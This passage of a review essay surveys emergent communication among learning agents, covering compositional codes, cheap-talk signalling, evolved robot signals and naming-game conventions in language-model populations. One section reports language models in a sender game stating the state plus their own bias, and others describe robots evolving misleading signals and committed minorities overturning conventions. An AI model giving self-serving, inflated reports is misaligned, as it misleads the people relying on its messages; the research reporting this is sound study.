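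Bailey and colleagues conclude that agents clearly need a vocabulary smaller than the number of things they must communicate if they are to form compositional codes. Restricting message length seems to hinder these codes, as longer messages generally helped them form in the studies reviewed. Rewarding agents for reusing a few symbols helped too, but a penalty that also shortened messages made agents worse at describing new combinations.

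### Long messages for common inputs

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse in neural networks. A speaker network had to tell a listener network which of 1,000 inputs it had received. The most common input came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousandth as often. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, nearly all messages were close to the limit, and the most frequent inputs had the longest messages.

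The preference for length came from the listener. Untrained speakers produced messages no longer than random typing would, but untrained listeners represented trained speakers' long messages as further apart from each other than short ones, which makes the long messages easier to distinguish. Speakers faced no penalty for using more symbols, so nothing counteracted this preference. People also prefer longer words in laboratory tasks where length takes no extra effort. The reason the most common inputs got the longest messages is less certain, but presumably these inputs had the most influence on training, so their messages moved furthest towards those the listener could easily distinguish.

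Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty proportional to message length. Frequent inputs now got shorter messages, but fewer training runs succeeded, and very large penalties prevented communication. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) improved on this with two changes. Its "lazy" speaker is penalized for length only once the pair communicates well, so it can explore long messages first. Its "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol and is trained on the average error across all guesses, so receiving information early reduces its error.

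The average lengths, weighted by how often each message or word occurs, were:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.40 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents with a length penalty | 7.22 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 3.78 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

Rita and colleagues also replaced individual symbols to see whether the listener changed its answer. With ordinary agents, it did so for only 11% of symbols, or about three per message. Neither the success rate nor the mutual information between messages and inputs would have shown that the other symbols had no effect.

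*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) argues from these experiments that neural agents develop human-like patterns when they face human-like pressures. The experiments support this for the brevity of messages, although the researchers imposed the pressure to keep messages short themselves.

### New learners

Another pressure comes from turnover. Children learn a language from a small sample of its possible sentences, and research on language evolution suggests that this favours regular languages. The process, called iterated learning, works as follows:

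1. A group of agents develops a code.
2. A newcomer learns it from a limited number of examples.
3. For anything it hasn't met, the newcomer extends the regularities it has found. Irregular parts that it never met disappear.
4. The newcomer's version becomes the model for the next learner.

To describe Kottur and colleagues' 64 objects, agents must learn 12 words if each word names one feature value, or 64 entries if each object has its own.

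With neural agents, researchers usually imitate turnover by replacing trained receivers with untrained ones. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) applies this method to Kottur and colleagues' game, with groups of up to five questioners and five answerers. It reports large gains on new objects, even in the version without memory. Bailey and colleagues describe a study in which Li and Bowling varied the share of receivers replaced at once. The codes became most compositional when all the receivers were replaced together, and new receivers learned the more compositional codes faster.

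Ease of learning may not be the whole explanation. According to a 2022 study by Rita, Tallec and others, receivers tend to overfit to the sender's early messages before the sender has worked out a good code. Replacing the receiver was the best way to prevent this, but standard methods against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, also worked.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) tested ease of learning more directly. Agents took turns as speaker and listener, and the speaker used one of 100 symbols to pick out an object from a scene. Listeners also learned to imitate the symbols they received. The researchers varied the strength of this imitation, trained groups of 100 agents until they succeeded 95% of the time, and then added a newcomer. The newcomer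 needed about 10,000 interactions to understand a group trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to understand one trained with the strongest imitation, where agents agreed more on which symbol to use.

Agreement was worth measuring because a population can succeed without it. In another experiment, half the agents only spoke and half only listened. They also reached 95% success, because the listeners learned each speaker's separate code. But two speakers describing the same scene chose the same symbol only 16% of the time, compared with 74% when agents alternated roles.

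This is good evidence that a shared code is easier to learn, partly because it has fewer symbols. The experiment doesn't show that turnover produces such a code, because the newcomer arrived after the code had formed and only listened. It also can't test compositionality, because every message was a single symbol. In a version with photographs of faces, symbols stood for groups of features that often occur together, such as smiling, young and blond.

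### Whether compositional codes generalise better

The main practical argument for compositional codes is that agents should be able to use them for combinations they have never met. Kottur and colleagues' results support this, and Bailey and colleagues cite another study, by Yi and others, in which topographic similarity strongly predicted success on new objects. However, they also describe several results that point the other way:

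- Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi found that agents learned a language whose words had no separate meanings just as quickly as a compositional one, and generalised equally well.
- Chaabouni and others found in 2020 that agents sometimes handled new combinations well with codes that scored poorly on topographic similarity and two other measures.
- Auersperger and Pecina found that in some settings a compositional code was necessary for generalising but not sufficient.

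Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Topographic similarity gives low scores to codes with synonyms or free word order, both common in human languages, so a code with a low score might still be compositional. The measure also describes only the sender's messages, while success on new objects depends on the receiver too. Photographs add another problem, because nobody knows which features the agents are communicating. Two studies used another network's representations to judge how similar the images were, and found that topographic similarity predicted generalisation poorly.

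Using generalisation itself as the measure avoids these problems, but it makes the original question circular. If a code counts as compositional because agents can use it for new objects, then compositional codes generalise by definition. Korbak and colleagues tested the measures on languages they had constructed, so they knew the correct classification of each. Only one measure, tree reconstruction error, classified every language correctly. It checks how well one can rebuild each message by combining representations of its basic concepts, so it requires knowing those concepts and the order in which to combine them.

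Bailey and colleagues recommend keeping both common tests and developing versions of topographic similarity that ignore word order. They believe nobody has explored such versions systematically. The recommendation seems sensible, though a measure that ignores word order could not distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". They also note that most speakers in these studies had fewer than about six million adjustable numbers and described simple objects, so it is uncertain whether the same pressures would produce compositional codes in much larger networks.

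## Which signals stay informative when interests conflict

Nearly all the codes described so far developed between agents that shared a reward. In the two-state game, agents that share a reward each get ½ + ½ *x y*, where *x* measures how far the sender's signals depend on the state and *y* how far the receiver's acts depend on the signals. If the sender instead earns 1 whenever the receiver gets the state wrong, the sender's payoff becomes ½ − ½ *x y*. If the receiver trusts the signals, the sender does best by swapping them. The receiver then does best by reversing its responses, so the sender swaps again. In the only equilibrium, *x* and *y* are both zero, so the signals are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them.

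A receiver should discount a message that the sender would gain by sending even if it were false. But most conflicts of interest are milder. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much factory capacity to build. The manager wants somewhat more capacity than headquarters does, but not an unlimited amount, so the advice may still be informative.

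### Cheap talk with a biased sender

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, commit the sender to nothing and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much it can convey when interests partly overlap. In the standard example, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the sender observes it. The receiver gets a message and chooses a number *y*. Their losses are

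receiver: (*y* − θ)²  sender: (*y* − θ − *b*)².

The receiver wants *y* to equal the state, and the sender wants it to be higher by the bias *b*.

Precise reports can't stay informative when the sender has a reason to exaggerate. If the receiver believed every number, a sender with a bias of 0.05 that observed 0.40 would report 0.45. A receiver that expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the sender a reason to add 0.10, and so on. Vague reports can stay informative because a sender that wants to exaggerate has to move to the next category, which may shift the receiver's estimate further than the sender wants.

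Suppose the sender reports only which of *N* intervals contains the state, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval. A sender exactly at the cut point *tᵢ* must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, *qᵢ* and *qᵢ*₊₁, so its ideal choice lies halfway between them:

*tᵢ* + *b* = (*qᵢ* + *qᵢ*₊₁)/2.

Writing the midpoints in terms of the cut points shows that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. Since the lengths add up to 1, the first interval has length

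ℓ₁ = (1 − 2*b* *N*(*N* − 1)) / *N*.

This has to be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*b* *N*(*N* − 1) < 1. With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are informative:

| Message | States | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The sender that observed 0.40 wants 0.45. Saying "middle" gets it 0.300 and saying "high" gets it 0.733, which is further from 0.45, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

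The limit falls to two messages once *b* reaches 1/12, and at 1/4 or more the sender can convey nothing. A receiver without any information chooses 0.5. At that bias, even a sender that observes 0 wants the receiver to choose at least 0.25, which is no closer to 0 than to 0.5, so it gains nothing by revealing that the state is low.

The sender also loses from its own incentive to exaggerate. By Jain and Roy's formula, the receiver's average loss is 1/(12*N*²) + (*N*² − 1)*b*²/3, and the sender's is higher by *b*². With *N* = 3 messages and a bias of *b* = 0.05, the receiver's loss is about 0.016 and the sender's about 0.018. If the sender could bind itself to report the exact state, the receiver's loss would fall to 0 and the sender's to 0.0025.

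The limit is only a maximum, because there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, although both would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. The bias may also vary, as in Jain and Roy's example, where the manager's wish for extra capacity grows when demand forecasts are good. In their main case, the manager could make five distinctions about local conditions after a weak forecast and none after a strong one.

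### Biased senders that learn

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this result to multi-agent reinforcement learning and describes it as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". The limit holds for agents at an equilibrium, but learners may never reach one.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that uses Q-learning and a receiver that always best-responds to the sender's current policy. They showed that no policy is stable if the sender is biased. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below it, nearly every state had its own message, but the meanings kept shifting. The sender learned that the message for the next state up got a better response and began sending that instead, the receiver adjusted its interpretation, and the sender inflated its reports again.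 Both agents earned more than they would have at the best equilibrium.

The receiver in this model has an unusual advantage because it always knows the sender's current policy. A receiver that adapted more slowly would presumably be wrong for part of each cycle. But Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both agents learned and the sender still conveyed a substantial amount of information.

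Neural agents can also learn to communicate when their interests partly conflict. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, notes that earlier work on competing agents had only negative results. The researchers used a modified sender-receiver game to vary how far the agents' interests conflicted. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms learned to communicate when they competed only partly, and they communicated more as the game became more cooperative. Communication emerged only when both agents benefited. The paper also separates communication from manipulation. That distinction matters for the measures of listening described earlier, because a misleading message can have as much causal influence on a receiver as a helpful one.

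### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one short message. A statistical procedure served as the receiver and estimated the state from the messages.

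The models usually stated a number equal to the state plus their bias, and they didn't use intervals. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The table compares how much information the messages carried about the state, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). It leaves out one model that often broke the required format.

| Bias | Most messages at equilibrium | Information at that equilibrium | Information from the models |
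|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of asking them to be honest made almost no difference.

These messages were informative, but it seems wrong to call them truthful, because a receiver that took the numbers literally would have made exactly the choice that was best for the sender. The models gained nothing by exaggerating here only because the statistical receiver had calculated how much to subtract.

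Four of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, these four stated a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have memorized the formula, since it is standard. When the researchers gave too high a number, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it with any regularity, in 9–35% of messages.

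Using intervals would have increased the sender's loss against this receiver, so the models had no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness helped the sender. It also had no second language model or repeated play, so it provides little evidence about what two such agents would settle on if each could adapt to the other.

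### What else can keep signals honest

Hasson's *Towards a General Theory of Biological Signaling* (1997) describes three ways animal signals can be reliable: through a trade-off between costs and benefits, by design, and by convention.

A trade-off can keep a signal honest if the sender loses more by lying than by telling the truth. Suppose that receivers treat any animal that gives a certain display as strong, and that the sender gains 5 points from this treatment. If a strong animal loses 2 points by displaying and a weak one loses 7, only strong animals benefit overall, so the display is honest. If both lose 2, both will display and receivers learn nothing. For the display to be honest, the gain must be larger than the strong animal's loss and smaller than the weak animal's.

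Some signals are reliable because they are physically connected to what they show. Biologists call such a signal an index. For example, only a large tiger can leave scratch marks high on a tree trunk. No penalty for lying is needed to keep these marks reliable, because a small tiger can't make them.

Repeated dealings can also discourage lying. Suppose a lie gains the sender *g* once, after which the receiver ignores it and it loses *v* in every later encounter. With a discount factor γ, honesty pays if

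*g* < γ*v* / (1 − γ).

If *g* is 3 and *v* is 1, the right side is 9 when γ = 0.9, so lying leaves the sender worse off. When γ = 0.5, the right side is only 1, and the sender is better off lying. For the threat of lost trust to deter lying, the receiver must also discover the lie and recognise the liar later. Recognising the liar would have been difficult on the wiki where OpenAI's agents left notes under short-lived usernames.

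Shared payoffs reduce the conflict. In the cheap-talk model, suppose the sender also bears a loss equal to *k* times the receiver's. The sender's ideal choice then moves from θ + *b* to θ + *b*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, a bias of 0.30 becomes an effective 0.15, so a sender that could convey nothing can now use two messages. Genetic relatedness has a similar effect in evolution, because an animal that helps a relative also helps spread copies of its own genes.

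Biologists have long disputed whether honest signals must be costly. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals are reliable because they are handicaps that only a high-quality animal can bear, and the peacock's train is the usual example. His argument holds for some signals, but it doesn't show that every honest signal is costly to its sender. In the display example, displaying could cost strong animals nothing, as long as it would cost weak ones more than 5. Hasson's scheme likewise treats handicaps as one type of signal among several. Crawford and Sobel's model is another counterexample, because some information gets through at no cost even though interests partly conflict.

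### Robots that compete for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested how relatedness and the level of selection affect signalling. Colonies of ten simulated robots searched for food in an arena measuring three metres by three metres. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

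Each robot could also switch on a blue light without any direct penalty. But a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its own place there, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Some colonies consisted of ten clones, and others of ten unrelated robots. The researchers chose the parents of the next generation either from the best 20% of individual robots or from the best 20% of colonies. They evolved 20 populations under each of the four combinations for 500 generations, and compared them with populations whose blue lights didn't work:

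| Colony members | Parents came from | Effect of working lights on the colony's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower |

With clones and colony selection, 12 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up near the poison, and seven of those avoided blue light. The food signal gave an average score of 260 and the poison signal 197, yet no population switched in the last 200 generations. Changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken the code, as with the timing code of Bernard's foragers.

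Misleading signals evolved when the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals. In all 20 such populations, robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of them robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots at first flashed at random, so the food became the brightest place because robots gathered there. This made blue light a useful cue, and robots evolved to approach it. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then keep rivals away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits the idea that receivers come to discount a misleading signal, though here they did so slowly.

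In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) compared five levels of relatedness, always selecting the best individuals. More closely related robots had more reliable signals (a correlation of 0.58) and higher scores (0.64). When the robots couldn't see blue light, relatedness no longer correlated significantly with their scores, so the signals seem to explain most of the benefit. How often robots lit up didn't correlate significantly with relatedness, which suggests that counting signals is a poor way to judge their honesty.

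The researchers repeated the experiment with a small penalty for using the light, and relatedness had a similar effect on reliability. So signals could be reliable without a direct penalty. This doesn't refute Zahavi, because his argument needs the penalties to differ, and every robot received the same penalty whether its light was helpful or misleading.

*Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar pattern in an evolution experiment with living bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals. In populations that evolved at lower relatedness, a gene involved in making the signal was less active, and the bacteria produced less of an enzyme.

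### Why the robots didn't go completely dark

An earlier study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of the food. In one experiment, each light came on at random half the time. The light near the food soon became brighter, and after nine generations the robots were significantly attracted to it.

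In the second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The information peaked at about 0.12 at generation 16, then fell sharply as robots stopped lighting up near the food. But it never reached zero in 500 generations, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between senders and receivers. When blue light reliably indicates food, a robot that lights up near food attracts rivals and loses feeding time. As more robots stop lighting up there, the light becomes a less reliable sign of food and other robots respond to it less. A robot that still lights up then loses very little, so selection becomes too weak to remove the mutations that keep turning the lights back on.

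Weak selection should also leave a lot of variation, and it did. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. The direct evidence for the feedback is weaker. The correlation between robots' attraction to light and selection against lighting up near food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

The researchers also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its usual value halfway through the experiment. Robots near food then lit up 8% of the time instead of 12%, as the explanation predicts. But the lights didn't become less informative, because the robots had also become better at finding food. With more robots gathered near it, their occasional lights still made the food easier to find.

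## How a population settles on a convention

The foraging robots could gain by misleading their rivals. Agents that only need to match each other have no such conflict, but they still have to settle on the same option when several are equally good. The two robots in the corridor managed this by learning about each other. In a population, each agent keeps meeting new partners, who have learned from other encounters.

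### The minimal naming game

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced this problem to a model with very simple agents. A population of *N* agents needs a name for one object. Each agent has an inventory, a list of names it has met, which is empty at the start. A game goes like this:

1. Chance picks two agents, a speaker and a hearer.
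2. The speaker says a random name from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty.
3. If the hearer has that name too, the game is a success, and both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the hearer doesn't have it, the game is a failure, and the hearer adds the name to its inventory.

Here is one way that four agents could reach agreement. The last four columns show the inventories after each game.

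| Game | Speaker, hearer | Name | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | ba (new) | failure | ba | ba | | |
| 2 | C, D | ko (new) | failure | ba | ba | ko | ko |
| 3 | B, C | ba | failure | ba | ba | ko, ba | ko |
| 4 | D, A | ko | failure | ba, ko | ba | ko, ba | ko |
| 5 | C, A | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ko |
| 6 | A, D | ba | failure | ba | ba | ba | ko, ba |
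| 7 | D, B | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ba |

Chance can affect the outcome until the end. In game 7, D could have said "ko" instead. B would then have added "ko" to its inventory, and the two names would have kept competing.

The population is nevertheless certain to agree eventually. From any state, one agent might speak twice to each of the others, using the same name every time, and everyone would then have only that name. Such a sequence is unlikely in any short run of games, but the chance that it never occurs shrinks to zero as the agents keep playing. Once everyone has only that name, nobody has another one to say, so the agreement lasts.

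### Why agreement comes suddenly

Baronchelli and colleagues found three phases in their simulations. In the first, most inventories are empty, so speakers invent names until about *N*/2 different names exist. In the second, agents collect several names each and games rarely succeed, with a success rate of only about 3*t*/*N*² after *t* games. In the third, one name quickly displaces all the others.

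A rough argument shows how many names the agents have to remember. Let *k* be the average number of names per agent when the total is at its peak. With *N*/2 names in circulation, a hearer has any given name with probability *q* ≈ 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one name to the population, and a success deletes about 2*k*. At the peak these balance:

1 − *q* = 2*k* *q*.

Since *q* is small, 4*k*²/*N* is about 1, and *k* is about ½√*N*. For 1,000 agents, that is about 16 names each. The total number of names therefore grows as *N*^(3/2). Setting the success rate 3*t*/*N*² equal to *q* shows that the time of the peak also grows as *N*^(3/2), as did the time to full agreement in the simulations. A population 100 times larger needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent.

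The final transition takes more games in a larger population, but its length grows as *N*^(5/4), more slowly than the length of the whole process. Its share of the process shrinks as *N*^(−1/4), so in relative terms it is ten times sharper in a population 10,000 times larger. Just before the transition, almost every agent knows the most popular name and several rivals. Each success with that name removes the rivals from two inventories, so agents say and recognise the rivals less often, which makes further successes with the popular name more likely. The exponent 5/4 is less certain than this explanation, because deriving it requires another exponent that the researchers measured in simulations.

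### People who named a face

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested a version of the game on people in 2015 (described in Baronchelli, 2026). Two participants saw the same face, and each proposed a name for it. They earned a reward if the names matched. Afterwards they could see each other's choice, but not what the rest of the group was doing. When anyone could be paired with anyone, one name spread until the whole group used it.

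Local names could persist when people could meet only a few fixed neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that no global convention appeared among people arranged in a line or in random networks with four neighbours each. The experiment is good evidence that people can create a convention without a leader or a view of the whole group, but it also shows that they may fail if they meet too few others.

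### Language models that match letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language-model agents. In the main experiments, 24 agents using the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's score, and both players' choices and the resulting points from the agent's last five encounters. It also included an instruction to maximise the agent's own points, given how the other player behaved.

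The prompt described a game of 100 rounds against a single "Player 2" and never mentioned a population, although the partner was a random member of the group each time. The agents were therefore unlikely to be trying to create a group-wide convention. They also had reason to treat the record as evidence of one partner's habits, and might have used it differently if they had known they were meeting strangers.

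Populations of all four models agreed on a letter. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds, where one round is as many pairings as there are agents. The older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about the same number of rounds. In the 2006 model, larger populations need more games per agent, probably because they invent more names that they must later eliminate. The language models instead chose from a fixed list.

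### How a shared history produces a bias

If all letters are equally good, each should win equally often. When the list contained the whole alphabet, "A" always won, but this is easy to explain because single agents strongly preferred it from the start. The more surprising results came from games with just two letters, Q and M:

| Model | Agents that chose M with an empty memory | Populations that agreed on M |
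|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the figures in the first column differs significantly from 50%. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the imbalance in the second column a collective bias. The bias is clear for the three Llama models, but the evidence for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

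The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through an agent's first few encounters:

1. With an empty memory, the agent picks M 50.8% of the time.
2. At its second encounter, it repeats its letter 99.4% of the time after a match, and switches letters 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. This favours neither letter, because the two agents in a mismatch simply swap.
3. By the third encounter, some agents have failed twice. Those that played M against Q and then Q against M choose M 84.8% of the time. Those with the mirror-image history choose Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, the share of M rises to 56.3%.
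4. M now produces more of the matches. If both partners choose M with probability 0.563, they match on M in 32% of encounters and on Q in 19%. More agents therefore have a memory of success with M, which makes them keep using it.

Nearly four fifths of the tilt at the third encounter comes from the agents that failed twice. It isn't known why Llama returns to M more readily than to Q. The final training that turns a language model into an assistant doesn't seem to be responsible. When agents running a version of Llama 3.1 without that training played with two random strings, they chose one of the strings 50.6% of the time at the first encounter and 63.0% at the second.

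Agents with an empty memory do not show this bias, but a single agent would show it if researchers gave it the right histories, so it is a little misleading to say that individual agents lack the bias. Interactions within the population produce those histories, and the choices agents make in response become part of them.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only one letter, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. These are the smallest numbers that converted everyone else:

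| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

The zero means Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without outside pressure. For the Llama models, the letter that usually wins is also harder to overturn. Claude's two numbers are equal, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that it had a bias. For comparison, Passaro and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% in experiments with people and 10–40% in theoretical models.

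The exact numbers depend on how long the researchers waited. For three of the models, they counted a minority as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 population rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

### Larger groups and more predictable winners

Querying a language model for every choice is too slow for very large populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by recording in advance how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of encounters. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are only 1,365 such histories. Simulated agents then looked up the probability for their current history and behaved much like agents that queried the model directly.

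The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words that often feature in stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created others where agents had been neutral, and reversed a few. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". The chosen word also varied between models. QwQ-32B and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

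The same word won more often as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few early chance matches can put either word into most agents' memories in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the model's slight tendency to favour one word after certain histories decides the result.

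For an infinitely large population, an equation without any chance in it describes the process. If *x_k* is the share of agents with history *k*, then

d*x_k*/d*t* = −*x_k* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ* *xⱼ* *P_k*(*i*, *j*),

where *P_k*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting one with history *j*. The first term counts agents that leave history *k* and the second counts those that arrive. Agreement on a word is stable if small departures from it die out. For most pairs, at least the stronger word passes this test. But for "less" and "more", Llama populations are unstable in both states of agreement, and large ones never settle.

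### Following the majority in groups of a thousand

Larger groups had the opposite problem in another experiment. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each the current opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

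*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where *m* is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The researchers call β the majority force. Suppose that 60% of agents have the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 0.69. Under proportional copying, as on the wiki, the probability would be 0.60 and the majority would have no tendency to grow.

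If β is below 1, the group stays divided. To become unanimous within a reasonable time, it needs a β of roughly ½ ln *N*, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. It needs this much because an agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other opinion with a probability of about *e*^(−2β). A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N* *e*^(−2β) dissenters at a time, and that number falls to one when β reaches ½ ln *N*.

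For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The largest groups that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. The researchers compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 members of informal human groups, but the comparison is loose because people in such groups do much more than choose between two labels. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation but don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

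The difference in design probably explains why increasing the group's size helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. In the naming game, an agent considers five encounters however large the population is. In the majority experiment, the list of opinions grows with the group, and the models followed it less closely as it got longer, although they didn't get much worse at counting such lists. Unanimity is also a stricter test than Flint and colleagues' requirement that 98% of recent pairings match.

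### Memory and the choice of partners

Agents without memory can agree only if they get information about the others another way. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran naming games with groups of ten agents and ten made-up labels. None of 45 groups agreed when the prompt left out past encounters. When it included a record of three or ten encounters, all 90 groups agreed at least briefly. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's agents needed no memory because each prompt listed every agent's current choice.

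More memory didn't always help a group agree. In groups made up of copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, five of nine runs ended in agreement when agents had three encounters in memory, but only one of nine did when they had ten. The other runs had reached agreement at some point and then lost it.

Saab and Abdallah also tested what happens when a program pairs agents that have similar preferences. They used groups that mixed four models, and compared three ways of pairing agents that had a memory:

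| Pairing | Groups that agreed in the final round |
|---|---|
| Similar agents meet | 21 of 126 |
| The same agents take part, but with random partners | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, drawn at random from the whole group | 78 of 126 |

Pairing similar agents kept cliques apart, but it did more damage by leaving some agents without a partner for long periods. Agents can also divide themselves. In *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches* (Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots play the naming game while they forage, and after a failed game, a robot is less willing to listen to that partner again. Subgroups may then almost stop communicating with each other and keep separate vocabularies.

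### Fixed networks

Passaro and colleagues put Flint and colleagues' simulated agents on fixed networks with 1,000 to 100,000 members. For three of the four models, agreement was slowest when each agent had four neighbours. In the worst case, it took 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. The network rarely changed which word a population settled on, but it did when GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he". Their populations almost always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet, but usually on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

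Sparse networks also produced agreement on one of the pairs that large Llama populations never settled. With four fixed neighbours per agent, every population agreed on either "young" or "old". No population agreed when the researchers kept the number of neighbours the same but reshuffled them before every encounter. Stable neighbours can apparently reach a local agreement that then spreads.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that fixed neighbours could also keep a group divided. They put 16 agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. More letters coexisted in the networks they call centralised, which had tight clusters or long paths between agents. A longer memory made groups on these networks settle faster, but into a divided state. It slowed settling in the better-mixed networks.

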